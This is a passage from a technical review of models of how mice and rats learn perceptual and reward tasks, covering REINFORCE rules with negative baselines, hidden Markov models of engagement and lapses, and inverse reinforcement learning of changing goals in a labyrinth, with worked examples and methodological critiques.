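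REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method, adjusts the policy directly in the direction that raises expected reward and keeps no running estimate of each action's value. Its learning rate α is therefore a step size, not the fraction of a prediction error that the learner corrects. If mice learn this way, the learned values that a Q-learning model assigns to them may not correspond to anything the animals store.

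A common variant replaces the reward r in the formula with r − c, where c is a constant called the baseline. Ashwood and colleagues compared four versions of their model: noise only (PsyTrack), REINFORCE with one learning rate, REINFORCE with a separate learning rate for each weight, and REINFORCE with a separate learning rate and baseline for each weight.

They fitted these to 6,000 trials from each of 13 mice, covering the period in which the animals went from guessing to more than 70% correct. For most mice, separate learning rates fitted considerably better than a single one. In every mouse, the bias had a higher learning rate than the stimulus weight, so side preferences came and went quickly while reliance on the patch built up slowly.

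To measure how much of the change was due to learning, Ashwood and colleagues calculated what fraction of the squared length of each inferred step in the two weights lay along the direction the rule prescribed. Averaged over the 13 mice, the fraction was 30% for REINFORCE with one learning rate and 92% for the version with baselines. They repeated the analysis on 19 rats that had learned to compare the loudness of two tones, a task that needs three weights. The versions without baselines again failed to explain the changes, but the version with baselines explained most of them.

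The jump from 30% to 92% is impressive, but 92% should be compared with about 50%, not 0, because with two weights, a step in a random direction would on average have half its squared length along any given line. The steps are also inferred, using a model that includes the learning rule. The 92% therefore describes how the model divides up weight changes that the rule helped to infer, and doesn't mean that the rule predicts 92% of the mice's behavior.

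Ashwood and colleagues showed in simulations that the accuracy of the split also depends on the assumed rule, and nobody knows the true rule of a real mouse. They recommend choosing among rules with the Akaike criterion, which correctly identified the rule in their simulations. For the real mice, the candidates included a rule that ignores reward. By the Akaike criterion, the version with baselines was best for more animals than any other rule, but the best rule varied considerably from mouse to mouse.

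### What a negative baseline does

Many of the fitted baselines were negative, and the positive ones tended to be greater than 1, even though the reward is always 0 or 1.

Suppose a patch of 50% contrast appears on the right (s = 0.5), and the mouse has a stimulus weight of 1 and no bias. It turns right, correctly, with probability 0.62. If it turns left instead, it gets no reward. With α = 0.1 and a baseline of −0.5, the effective reward r − c is 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5. The change in the stimulus weight is 0.1 × 0.5 × (−1) × 0.62 × 0.5, or about −0.016. The weight falls from 1 to 0.984, so the mouse becomes slightly more likely to repeat the mistake. The table gives the changes for the same patch under other baselines.

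| Baseline c | Change after a correct choice | Change after an error | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −0.009 | +0.047 | +0.012 |
| 0.5 | +0.009 | +0.016 | +0.012 |
| 0 | +0.019 | 0 | +0.012 |
| −0.5 | +0.028 | −0.016 | +0.012 |

The last column weights each change by how often the mouse makes that choice, and it is the same in every row. In general, a constant baseline doesn't change the average direction of learning, only how much individual steps scatter around it. Engineers use baselines to reduce that scatter. *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Weaver, 2013) shows that, in the limit of unbiased gradient estimates, the best constant for this is the long-run average reward. That would be about 0.5 for a mouse that is guessing and closer to 0.9 for a trained one. In the example, the steps scatter about seven times as much with a baseline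 of −0.5 as with 0.5, so a designer would have no reason to choose a negative baseline.

A negative baseline adds a constant bonus to the reward for every choice. With c = −0.5, the effective reward is 1.5 for a correct choice and 0.5 for an error, which is the ordinary reward of 1 or 0 plus 0.5. The bonus strengthens whatever choice the mouse just made, so a negative baseline amounts to reward learning plus a habit of repeating choices. The choice kernel describes this same perseveration in bandit tasks.

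An analyst who inferred the mouse's values by taking the effective reward literally would wrongly conclude from the same arithmetic that the mouse finds a burst of noise and a two-second wait a third as good as sugar water.

### Fitting the rule mouse by mouse

In the preprint *Inferring learning rules during de novo task learning*, Geadah and Pillow (2025) extended the approach to 31 mice, with a median of 12,708 training trials per mouse. They selected mice that had progressed to the next stage of the task, so their results describe successful learners. Their model has five weights: a bias and one weight each for patches on the left, patches on the right, the previous choice, and the side that was correct on the previous trial.

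Geadah and Pillow first compared policy-gradient learning with temporal-difference learning, a comparison that Ashwood and colleagues had left for later. The temporal-difference learner works much like the basic Q-learner, with one value for turning left and one for turning right. Because a faint patch is hard to see, it also weighs these values by its belief about where the patch is. They showed mathematically that, at any one moment, this learner's choices follow nearly the same S-shaped curve as those of the logistic model, so only changes in choices from trial to trial can distinguish the two. On that test, the policy-gradient model fitted better with the same number of weights. However, Geadah and Pillow tested only one standard temporal-difference model, and a more elaborate one might do better.

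They then let each of the five weights have its own learning rate, baseline, noise level and rate of decay toward 0.

- **Side-specific learning.** Individual mice learned to respond to one side faster than the other. Across the group neither side had the advantage, so this was a trait of each animal and not of the equipment.
- **Negative baselines.** Baselines were below 0 across the group (p < 0.001). A mouse that prefers turning right and misses a patch on the left is then more likely to turn right at the next left patch too. Early in training, the inferred weights for both sides did move together in the mouse's preferred direction.
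- **No need for separate forgetting.** Removing the decay term didn't significantly worsen the fit, and Geadah and Pillow concluded that the negative baseline was already accounting for what looked like forgetting.

They also tested for the effect without a model. After an error, mice earned a reward on the next trial less often than in shuffled data. This fits a negative baseline, but at least two other processes would produce the same pattern. The software tended to repeat an easy patch after an error, so a mouse with a strong side preference was more likely to face the patch it had just missed. Errors also cluster in time. If a mouse is right 55% of the time in the first half of training and 85% in the second, it is right 70% of the time overall but only about 63% of the time after an error, because most errors come from the first half. Shuffling trials across the whole of training would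 not control for this. The repeated patches don't affect the fitted baseline, because the model accounts for the patch shown on each trial. Pan-Vazquez and colleagues trained mice without these repeats, so their data would allow a cleaner version of the model-free test.

Geadah and Pillow's likelihoods are weaker evidence than predictions for new animals. They held out 10% of trials, but in their main comparisons they scored the rules on all trials, including the 90% used for fitting, which favors rules with more parameters.

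Another model lets the learning rate drift over training. For mice on the standard schedule, the rate fluctuated and then rose, and its average closely followed average accuracy (a correlation of 0.92). Two smooth averages that both rise will correlate strongly whatever their cause, so this correlation means little by itself. For Pan-Vazquez and colleagues' mice, which saw every contrast from the start, the learning rate fell sharply. The difference between the two schedules is more informative, since it suggests that an estimated learning rate depends on the training schedule as well as the animal.

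A change in the fitted learning rate could also reflect a change in how much the animal values reward. The rule multiplies α by the reward, so doubling α has the same effect on the weights as doubling how much each outcome counts. Geadah and Pillow note that inferring a changing learning rate is akin to inferring a changing perception of reward. Inverse temperature and reward sensitivity trade off similarly in bandit tasks. A mouse whose fitted learning rate rises may be learning more from each drop, or may be thirstier, and more trials do not resolve the ambiguity. The shrinking drops can't explain the rise on their own, because they should have pushed the estimate down.

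### Letting a neural network supply the rule

All of these fits assume that the true rule is some version of REINFORCE. Liu and colleagues dropped that assumption. They kept the logistic choice model, with its two interpretable weights, and had a neural network work out how the weights change. Their procedure is short enough to give in full:

1. Set both weights to 0, since mice start at chance.
2. On each trial, use the current weights and the patch to calculate the probability of the choice that the mouse actually made.
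3. Give the network the patch, the choice, the reward and the current weights. Its output is a change for each weight. Add the changes to the weights.
4. Go through all the trials in this way and add up the logarithms of the probabilities.
5. Adjust the network's internal parameters to raise the total, and repeat.

The basic network has two layers of 32 units and takes only the current trial as input. A second, recurrent version keeps an internal memory across trials, so the size of an update can depend on what happened earlier.

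Liu and colleagues used the first 10,000 trials of 12 mice and scored each model on mice left out of the fit. After each prediction, the network receives the held-out mouse's real choice and outcome, so it doesn't have to infer the mouse's whole history. The middle column gives the held-out log-likelihoods, summed over all 12 mice. The right-hand column converts each into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to a mouse's actual choice.

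| Model | Held-out log-likelihood | Typical probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | −83,178 | 50.0% |
| REINFORCE, baseline not allowed below 0 | −68,532 | 56.5% |
| REINFORCE | −60,576 | 60.4% |
| Small recurrent network that predicts choices directly | −60,564 | 60.4% |
| REINFORCE, with previous trial as an extra input to choice | −60,504 | 60.4% |
| Network rule, current trial only | −60,360 | 60.5% |
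| Network rule, with previous trial as an extra input to choice | −60,168 | 60.6% |
| Recurrent network rule | −59,892 | 60.7% |

The recurrent network rule beat REINFORCE by 684 units of log-likelihood, and the advantage was consistent enough across mice that chance is an unlikely explanation. The gain per choice is very small, but that doesn't make the difference between rules unimportant, because much of the behavior in this period is close to guessing, which no rule could predict. Still, REINFORCE with a free baseline already captures most of what these models can predict. When Liu and colleagues trained the models on about the first 5,500 trials and predicted the next 500, the recurrent network rule was again the best and REINFORCE without negative baselines was again the worst. The small recurrent network that predicts choices directly did better on this test than on the earlier one,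 beating the network rule that sees only the current trial.

The recurrent rule made larger updates after a run of rewarded trials than after a run of unrewarded ones, and the gap widened as the run lengthened from one trial to four. Rewards 27 to 30 trials back had a weaker but still detectable effect. REINFORCE has no such memory. To test whether fast learners, which have more rewarded runs, had created the pattern, Liu and colleagues simulated a mixture of fast and slow learners without any memory. The recurrent network did not consistently find a memory effect in the simulated data. The simulation doesn't cover changes within a single animal, however. A mouse that alternates between attentive and disengaged spells would get more rewards and make larger updates while attentive, and a network with a memory could learn that association.

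### What the non-negative baseline comparison tests

The basic network also produced negative updates after errors, although nothing in its design favors them. This is the best evidence so far that the negative baseline isn't just an artifact of REINFORCE. Liu and colleagues also report that forbidding negative baselines worsens held-out prediction, and they take this as a sign that negative baselines matter to how mice learn.

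The comparison applied the ban on negative baselines to REINFORCE but not to the neural network. The ban made REINFORCE's score 7,956 units worse, more than ten times the gain from replacing REINFORCE with the recurrent network. So if one uses REINFORCE, the baseline has to be free to go below 0. The comparison doesn't show whether a network that could not reinforce errors would predict worse, or whether a non-negative baseline combined with an explicit habit term would predict just as well.

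There is also reason to expect a much worse fit without the negative baseline, whatever mice do after errors. Liu and colleagues' models contain no noise term, so the bias weight can change only through the learning rule. Mice drift into long spells of turning mostly one way. A negative baseline lets the model follow those spells by pushing the bias toward every choice the mouse makes, right or wrong. Without it, an error either leaves the bias unchanged or pushes it the other way, so the model lags behind. Some of the 7,956 units probably reflect the model's ability to follow these spells, not how mice learn from mistakes.

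### How far to trust the inferred rules

Liu and colleagues are frank about the limits of their method, and their simulations put numbers on several of them.

Liu and colleagues pool animals because a network needs a lot of data. When they simulated a population in which half the animals learned fast and half slowly, the fitted rule lay in between and described neither half. Real mice may pose the same problem, since Geadah and Pillow found large differences between individuals. For example, Liu and colleagues' pooled rule treats left and right differently, but neither side was favored across Geadah and Pillow's 31 mice, so the asymmetry may just reflect which 12 animals were in the pool.

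The choice model is fixed in advance. When a simulated animal multiplied its inputs but the analysis assumed a weighted sum, the error in the recovered rule rose by 62%. The method also depends on a good estimate of the initial weights. An estimate that was off by 2 increased the error almost twelvefold, although 0 is a reasonable estimate for mice that begin at chance.

The rule is deterministic and does not change over training. Random drift in the weights as large as the learning rate made the recovered rule five times less accurate. Ashwood and colleagues' analysis suggests that real weights drift somewhat, at least under simpler rules. A fixed rule also conflicts with Geadah and Pillow's shifting learning rates, although the recurrent network may account for some of that change. Fitting separate networks to the first and second halves of training gave no improvement.

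Networks that started from different random settings reached similar likelihoods but ended up with modestly different rules. All of the rules had negative updates after errors, an asymmetry between sides and a memory for past rewards, so these broad features are much more reliable than the exact size of an update for a given patch.

The agreement among the three studies is also weaker support than it seems, because Jonathan Pillow is an author of all three, all use the logistic choice model, and Liu and colleagues took their 12 mice from the data set that Ashwood and colleagues had prepared. Only the rats did a different task, and the same group analyzed their data with the same method.

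### Perseveration, forgetting or the wrong model?

Liu and colleagues leave open whether the negative baseline comes from perseveration, forgetting, or a mismatch between the model and the mouse. Geadah and Pillow link it to forgetting and to an aversive response to errors. An aversive response is hard to fit into the learning rule, because if the noise burst acted as a punishment, the effective reward after an error would be below 0 and the mouse would become less likely to repeat the mistake. The noise could still upset the mouse enough to impair its next few choices, but that would be an effect on performance rather than learning.

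Forgetting and perseveration make different predictions only in some circumstances. In the worked example, the stimulus weight drops from 1 to 0.984 after an error, and a little forgetting would have the same effect. If the weight were −1, so that the mouse tended to turn the wrong way, forgetting would move it toward 0, while a baseline of −0.5 would move it further from 0 after an error, to about −1.009. The mice's stimulus weights were mostly positive, so Liu and colleagues could show their fitted rule only for weights of 0 and above. Consistent with this, their simulations recovered the rule most accurately from simulated animals that started out performing below chance.

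Perseveration seems the more likely of the two explanations. Early in training, both side weights in Geadah and Pillow's mice moved in the preferred direction, which simple forgetting wouldn't cause. Their model already has a weight for the previous choice, so a tendency to repeat only the last choice can't be the whole explanation. A habit built up over many trials could be. Mismatch remains possible because none of these choice models has a term for lapses or disengagement, and a free baseline may absorb some of their effects. A direct test would be to fit a rule with a non-negative baseline and a slowly decaying record of past choices, then check whether it predicts held-out mice as well as the rule with a negative baseline does.

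## Switches of strategy and disengagement within animal sessions

The learner models described so far give an animal one way of choosing, which stays the same or changes gradually. Lapses, which are errors on easy trials that don't depend on the stimulus, are hard to fit into this picture, and they can make up 10–20% of trials even in well-trained rodents. Researchers usually account for them by adding a lapse rate to the logistic choice model. This assumes that the animal ignores the stimulus with a fixed probability on each trial, regardless of what happened on earlier trials, so lapses should be scattered randomly through a session. Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making* and found that mice mostly lapse in bouts.

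### A logistic model for each hidden state

Ashwood and colleagues used a hidden Markov model, assuming that a mouse is always in one of a few states that cannot be observed directly, and that its state on each trial depends only on its state on the trial before. Each state has a logistic choice model with its own stimulus weight and bias weight.

A table of switching probabilities gives the chance of staying in each state or moving to any other. The lapse model is a special case with two states, in which the chance of lapsing is the same whatever the mouse did on the previous trial.

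The weights below are invented, but they show how an engaged state differs from a biased one.

| | Engaged | Biased left |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus weight | 3 | 1 |
| Bias weight | 0 | −1.4 |
| Turns right when a full-contrast patch is on the right | 95% | 40% |
| Turns right when a full-contrast patch is on the left | 5% | 8% |
| Chance of staying in the state for another trial | 96% | 92% |
| Average stay | 25 trials | 12.5 trials |

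The average stay in a state, counted in trials, is 1 divided by the chance of leaving it on each trial. A mouse in the left-biased state still responds correctly to most left patches, so only its errors on right patches reveal the state.

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.9 that the mouse is engaged, and the mouse then misses an easy patch on the right. An engaged mouse would rarely do this, so the probability falls to about 0.35. A second such miss would lower it to 0.05, while a correct response would instead raise it to 0.60. The correct response would also raise the estimate for the missed trial from 0.35 to 0.53, because an engaged mouse is more likely to get the next patch right. The full calculation therefore runs forward and then backward through the session, so that every estimate uses both earlier and later choices.

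The researchers don't know the weights or switching probabilities in advance, so they start from a guess and alternate between two steps. First they calculate the probability that the mouse was in each state on each trial. Then they refit each state's logistic model, counting each trial in proportion to that state's probability, and update the switching probabilities from the expected number of switches. They repeat both steps until the estimates barely change.

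### What trained mice do

Ashwood and colleagues fitted this model to 37 mice that had already learned the wheel task. They used only the first 90 trials of each session, in which the patch was equally likely to appear on either side. The inputs were the patch, a constant bias, the previous choice and the side of the previous patch.

A model with three states predicted held-out choices better than the lapse model in all 37 mice, with accuracy 2.8% higher on average. Its accuracy was also 4.2% higher than that of a logistic model with a single strategy, which predicted 78% of choices. Most mice had an engaged state, with a large stimulus weight and small weights on other factors, and two biased states, with small stimulus weights and a strong preference for one side. One example mouse was correct on 90% of trials in the engaged state and about 60% in each biased state, so its overall accuracy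 of 80% did not match its performance in any state.

The median mouse spent 69% of its trials engaged. Mice typically stayed in the engaged state for 24 trials at a time and in the biased states for 12 or 13. Under the lapse model, a mouse that lapses on 20% of trials would lapse for only 1.25 trials in a row on average. Mice switched state in 83% of the 2,017 sessions, so the states did not just reflect differences between sessions.

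The model also fitted a second group of mice, which judged how fast a light was flashing, better than the lapse model did. Describing these mice required a fourth state, in which they tended to repeat rewarded choices. They usually began a session in a biased state and then warmed up. In a task with moving dots, the model fitted 24 of 27 people better than the lapse model, but the two states it found in people differed mainly in which answer they favored. People used the stimulus in both states, so the human data are not good evidence for disengagement.

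### Discrete states or a slow drift?

A mouse whose attention faded gradually would also make errors in clusters, and a hidden Markov model would split the gradual change into steps. To check for this, Ashwood and colleagues compared their three-state model with PsyTrack, which lets the weights drift smoothly. The three-state model predicted held-out choices better for every mouse. When they simulated choices from both kinds of process, the two models predicted the choices generated by drifting weights about equally well. Slow drift therefore probably would not have made the three-state model clearly better on the real data.

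This is good evidence against one kind of drift, in which the weights change by small random steps. It doesn't show that there are exactly three states, because prediction kept improving slightly with four and five. Ashwood and colleagues chose three because the three-state model was easier to interpret. Adding a fourth state split the engaged state into two with slightly different biases, as one would expect if the bias varied continuously.

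In other rodent data, the states are not always clearly distinct. For two example rats in *Diurnal rhythms of choice*, the three states differed mainly in how strongly the stimulus drove choice, which could easily be a difference of degree. *Sex-biased computations underlying differential set shift performance in mice* describes trials on which a mouse seemed to be in two states at once, following a light and favoring one side. Mice probably do sometimes change strategy abruptly, but the number of states and the boundaries between them depend partly on the model.

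### Evidence from outside the choices

If the states are real, they should show up in measurements that the researchers did not use to find them. In all 37 mice, the distribution of response times differed between the engaged and biased states, and the slowest responses came mostly from the biased ones. In the flashing-light task, mice were slightly more likely to give no response when disengaged. Both results support a real change in engagement, but a gradual loss of attention would also slow responses.

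Ashwood and colleagues left the link with arousal, which researchers often measure by pupil size, to later work. *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* studied mice at levels of arousal from drowsy to high by letting them run on a wheel and leaving long gaps between trials. These mice also switched between several performance states, and their arousal and spontaneous movements predicted the switches.

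*What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments* (Durstewitz, Averbeck and Koppe, 2025) reviews experiments in which sudden jumps in animals' performance coincided with rapid changes in activity in the prefrontal cortex and other brain areas. The recordings show that behavior and brain activity can change abruptly together. They don't show that lapses come from a separate disengaged state, because the animals were learning or switching rules.

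### States that appear during training

A fixed set of states suits a trained mouse better than a mouse still learning the task, so Bruijns, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite hidden Markov models can dissect the complexities of learning*, let the number of states grow. Their model adds a state when no existing state describes the mouse's behavior well, and it penalizes needless states. Each state's weights can also drift between sessions, so the model can describe both sudden and gradual learning.

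The model was fitted separately to each of 134 mice learning the wheel task, with about 14,800 trials per mouse. Most mice went through three stages. At first they ignored the patch, often turning the wheel mostly one way. Then they responded to patches on one side and guessed when the patch was on the other. Finally they responded to patches on both sides, and they spent roughly 60% of their sessions improving at this.

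Mice came to rely more on the patch both gradually, within a state, and suddenly, when a new state appeared. Their side preferences and tendency to repeat choices changed mainly when a new state appeared. Early side preferences did not predict later ones. Of 56 mice that suddenly began responding to one side, 31 had shown the same preference before and 25 had not.

Most new states appeared at the start of a session. This is hard to explain with the learning rules fitted to the same task, which change the weights only after a choice and its outcome, and so never overnight. But Bruijns and colleagues' model holds each state's weights constant within a session, so some gradual learning during one day may appear as a jump at the start of the next day's session.

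Bruijns and colleagues warn that ignoring long blocks of poor performance distorts estimates of a model's parameters. They also found such blocks, often toward the end of a session, but fewer than they expected from Ashwood and colleagues' results. A single state dominated most sessions. The two studies looked at different phases of training, and Bruijns and colleagues think their model used most of its states on the large changes caused by learning. How often a mouse appears disengaged therefore depends on what other changes in behavior the model has to capture, and on how much drift the researchers allow within a state.

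### Are lapses a form of exploration?

In *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021) propose that a rat often lapses even when it knows exactly what the stimulus is. They suggest that the rat is still unsure what each response is worth, so it sometimes tries the one that looks worse in order to learn more.

Pisupati and colleagues had rats judge whether a series of clicks, flashes or both was faster or slower than 12.5 per second. The rats lapsed on 21% of trials with clicks alone, 17% with flashes alone and 6% with both. To test whether having both signals reduced lapses by holding the rats' attention better, the researchers mixed in trials on which the flashes came at an uninformative rate. These trials were just as attention-grabbing, but lapses increased, which suggests that the rats' uncertainty mattered more than how noticeable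 the signals were.

The more important test changed the rewards. In a softmax, the probability of the better response on the easiest trials rises with the value of its reward but never quite reaches 1. For example, if the usual 24-microliter drop is worth 1 and the inverse temperature β is 3, a rat errs on 5% of the easiest trials. If value is proportional to volume, a 36-microliter drop would cut this to 1%, and a 16-microliter drop would raise it to 12%. Errors should change only on the side with the changed reward. If rats were instead guessing without regard to the stimulus, a larger reward on the right should draw more guesses to the right and change the errors on both sides.

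Pisupati and colleagues made the right-hand reward drop larger or smaller in two groups of three rats. Lapses on the right fell when the drop was larger and rose when it was smaller, but lapses on the left did not change. Rewarding five rats for half of their wrong choices on one side also increased lapses only on that side. When a light showed the rats which port to choose, they made almost no errors, whatever the drop size, so a general bias toward the better-rewarded side is unlikely to explain the changes in lapses.

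These results rule out simple random guessing fairly convincingly, although the groups were small. They are weaker evidence against the states that Ashwood and colleagues found. In the invented example above, a left-biased mouse misses 60% of easy right patches but only 8% of easy left ones. If a smaller reward on the right made a rat spend more time in a state like that, lapses would rise almost entirely on the right. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers would need to fit state models to sessions with changed rewards and check whether the extra lapses come in bouts.

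The two accounts may also overlap. Ashwood and colleagues list exploration among the possible reasons for switching states, and *Tonic exploration governs both flexibility and lapses* attributes lapses, as well as the ability to adapt, to a constant background level of exploration. If lapses reflect exploration, treating them as noise discards evidence about what the animal expects from each response.

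### Switching between learning strategies

The states in the wheel task describe how a mouse responds to a patch, not how it learns from reward. Venditto, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic reinforcement learning reveals time-dependent shifts in strategy during reward learning*, put learning rules inside the states. They reanalyzed data from 20 rats doing a version of the two-stage task, in which the first choice led to one of two reward ports 80% of the time and to the other 20%. One port gave a reward on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these probabilities swapped without warning.

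Venditto and colleagues' model runs four learning rules in parallel. One is a planning rule. If a rat reaches a port by the rarer route and finds water there, this rule favors the other first choice, which usually leads to that port. Another repeats rewarded choices regardless of the route. The other two ignore reward and track the rat's past choices and the ports it has visited. The model weights the values from all four rules and a fixed side preference differently in each hidden state, then passes their sum through a softmax to get choice probabilities.

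A model with three states predicted held-out choices better than a model with one. A fourth state improved prediction slightly more, but it differed from rat to rat, so Venditto and colleagues kept three. The median rat began a session by favoring ports it had not visited recently, which the researchers interpret as exploration. The weight on planning then rose from 0.78 to 1.47. In the state that usually came last, the rats planned less and repeated their choices more.

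Measurements that the model had not used differed between states. The rats started their next trial sooner in the planning state than in the last state, even after allowing for the time elapsed in the session. In four other rats, neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, reflected the expected value of a port most strongly in the planning state. However, elapsed time explained more of the variation in these measurements than the states did. It accounted for 12% of the variation in the pauses between trials, and the states added about 2%.

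Venditto and colleagues acknowledge that their model's states may approximate a continuous change, or make up for learning rules that don't match the rats' own. All the states share learning rates, so the model cannot describe a rat that stops learning when it disengages. Le, Yildirim and colleagues (2023), in *Mixtures of strategies underlie rodent behavior during reversal learning*, found mixed strategies in another reward task, in which even expert mice handled reversals poorly. Changing strategies are therefore not limited to the two-stage task.

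### What ignoring the states does to a fitted learner

Suppose a subject plays 40 games of 10 trials each, with a new pair of options in every game. Option A is always rewarded and option B never is, and the subject sees both outcomes whichever it picks. It learns from them with α = 0.2 and β = 5. For 10 games in a row, or 100 trials, it stops attending and presses at random. The table gives the expected share of choices of A, so it contains no sampling noise.

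| Outcomes seen in the game | Choices of A while attending | Choices of A over the whole session | Best fit with one strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 67% | 68% |
| 2 | 86% | 77% | 77% |
| 3 | 92% | 81% | 81% |
| 5 | 97% | 85% | 85% |
| 9 | 99% | 87% | 87% |

A single-strategy model fits best with an inverse temperature (β) of about 1.9, although the true value is 5. The fitted learning rate rises from 0.2 to about 0.4, because random presses lower the plateau of the learning curve more than they slow the first few steps toward it. The subject therefore appears to learn twice as fast as it does and to be less than half as sensitive to reward. Fixing β at 5 causes the opposite error in the learning rate, which falls to about 0.075.

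The fitted curve matches the averaged choices to within a percentage point, so a plot of average performance would not reveal the problem. The order of the errors would reveal it, because 50 of the roughly 84 errors expected in the session fall in the 100 unattended trials. A model that gave those trials their own state would recover the true parameters if it identified the trials correctly.

Venditto and colleagues simulated a rat that switched between planning, habit and a side preference. A model that assumed one unchanging strategy described the rat as a steady mixture of all three and could fail to recover its learning rates, while a three-state model recovered them. But they generated the choices with that same three-state model, which makes recovery easier than it would be with a real animal.

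A method by Li and colleagues assumes only an engaged and a disengaged state, and uses the disengaged one to keep noisy trials from distorting the fitted learner. This suits a subject that has stopped paying attention, but it is riskier when what the subject wants has changed. Venditto and colleagues suggest that their rats' late-session state may come from having drunk enough water. If so, reward has less influence late in the session because water is worth less to the rats, and setting those trials aside would make the rats seem equally thirsty throughout the session.

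## Changing goals inferred from animals moving freely

If a rat's thirst fades during a session, a learner model with a fixed reward sensitivity will misdescribe the rat's behavior. Inverse reinforcement learning can in principle follow the change, because it estimates the rewards. But choices between two ports reveal little about what else an animal might want. A mouse moving freely in a maze can look for water, go home or wander, and each step is evidence of where it is heading. Since 2022, several groups have tried to infer from such paths what a mouse wants and when that changes.

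### The labyrinth recordings

Most of this work uses one set of recordings of mice in a labyrinth, which Rosenberg and colleagues published in 2021. A mouse enters from its home cage at a central junction, where the path splits in two, and after six such splits the paths end at 64 dead ends. The junctions and dead ends together make 127 nodes. At each node the mouse can go left, go right, turn back or stay.

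Ten thirsty mice could get water from a port at one dead end of the maze, at most once every 90 seconds. Ten other mice were not thirsty and had no port. Each mouse could enter and leave the maze freely in the dark for seven hours, and each made more than a hundred trips into it. Meister noted that mice learn the route to the water after about ten rewards, so most of the recording shows animals that know their way. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the animal already understands its environment, which is more reasonable here than in the wheel task.

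### Goal maps with drifting weights

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (2022), allowed the reward to change during a trip. They describe it with a few goal maps, each of which gives the reward attached to every place in the maze. One map might have a high reward at the water port and nothing elsewhere, and another a high reward at home. The reward of place s at time t is a weighted sum of the maps:

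r_t(s) = α_1,t · u_1(s) + α_2,t · u_2(s) + …

Here u_1(s) is the value of place s on the first map and α_1,t is the weight of that map at time t. The maps stay fixed, while each weight follows a random walk, as in PsyTrack. With 127 places and 20 seconds, two maps and their weights need 294 numbers, whereas a separate reward for each place at each second would need 2,540.

The mouse's policy is a softmax over the long-run value of each action. If action a leads from place s to place s′, then:

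Q_t(s, a) = r_t(s) + γ · V_t(s′), where V_t(s′) = log Σ e^(Q_t(s′, a′))

The sum runs over the actions a′ available at s′, and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. There is no inverse temperature β because the size of the weights already sets how consistently the mouse chooses higher-valued actions. As a result, a mouse that only becomes more erratic late in a trip will look as if it wants everything less. The formula also calculates the value at time t as if the current rewards would last forever, so the modeled mouse never plans for wanting to go home after a drink.

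Ashwood and colleagues start from random maps and weights, then alternate between two steps until the estimates settle. In the first, they hold the weights fixed and adjust the maps to make the recorded moves more probable, with a penalty on large map values. In the second, they hold the maps fixed and adjust the weights, with a penalty on sudden jumps. They choose the number of maps, the discount factor and the penalty strengths that best predict trips left out of the fit.

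Ashwood and colleagues first tested the method on 200 simulated trips through a grid of 25 squares. The simulated animal had a water map and a home map, and over 50 steps its weight on water fell while its weight on home rose. The method recovered both maps and both weights accurately. But it predicted held-out data equally well with two maps and with three, and they reported the fit with two because they knew the simulation used two. The simulated animal also followed the model's assumptions exactly, so the test doesn't show how well the method works on an animal that departs from them.

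### What the maps show in thirsty and unrestricted mice

For the real mice, Ashwood and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to select similar trips, because the model uses the same weights for every trip. This selection also removed roughly the first 25 trips of each animal. It left 200 trips by thirsty mice and 207 by the others, recorded in one-second steps.

In the thirsty mice, prediction stopped improving after two maps, one with a high reward at the water port and one with a high reward at home. A third map repeated the water map. The port was the most rewarding place at the start of a trip, but home became more rewarding after about six seconds. The mice without a port also had a home map. Their other map, which Ashwood and colleagues call the "explore" map, had rewards at many places in the maze, with a very low reward at home and a very high one near the entrance. For these mice,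 the dead end where the thirsty group had the port was about as rewarding as the average place.

That contrast between the groups is the best evidence that the method can detect what an animal wants, because the experimenters controlled thirst and water and the inferred rewards differed as expected. The test is easy, though, since anyone watching the thirsty mice run to the port would reach the same conclusion.

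The change over time is harder to interpret. Ashwood and colleagues attribute the fall in the water weight to satiation and fatigue. But the port is six moves from the central junction, so a mouse moving one node per second reaches it after about six seconds, just when home becomes more rewarding. The port then gives no more water for 90 seconds, so even a thirsty mouse has good reason to leave. The selected trips also followed a similar course. The weights may therefore reflect the usual order of events on a trip to the port rather than a decline in thirst.

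### Goals that switch

Three later methods replace the drifting mixture with a small set of separate goals that the mouse pursues one at a time. The methods differ mainly in what determines when the mouse switches goals.

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) introduced hierarchical inverse Q-learning. Each goal has its own reward function, and the chance of switching depends only on the current goal, as in the hidden Markov models of choice described earlier. Fitting alternates between the same two steps as in those models, but re-estimates each goal's rewards instead of a logistic model. On the selected labyrinth trips, the method predicted held-out moves better than dynamic inverse reinforcement learning in both groups of mice. The Bayesian information criterion favored two goals in each group, which Zhu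 and colleagues called "thirsty" and "tired" in the mice with a port, and "exploring" and "tired" in the others.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SWIRL, a method that adds two kinds of dependence. The chance of switching depends on where the mouse is as well as on its current goal, so a mouse can become likely to change goals on reaching the port. The reward for a place can also depend on the places the mouse visited just before. Ke and colleagues cut the whole record of the thirsty mice into 238 sequences of 500 steps, rather than selecting similar trips. With three goals, which they named water, home and explore, visits to the port usually fell near the end of a water segment and visits to home near the end of a home segment, although the model wasn't given either location. Under the explore goal, leaving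 the port had a value of 1.0 and staying there 0.4, which fits a port that has just run dry.

*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) uses a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of the sequence so far, to set the weight of each goal at each step. The method, PRISM, can therefore represent a switch that depends on something building up over time, such as fatigue. In a test on a simulated animal that became more likely to give up each time it hit a barrier, PRISM predicted the animal's moves slightly better than hierarchical inverse Q-learning.

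| Method | What determines the goal | Labyrinth data | Goals reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic inverse reinforcement learning | Smoothly drifting weights, the same for every trip | 200 trips with a port, 207 without | Water and home; explore and home |
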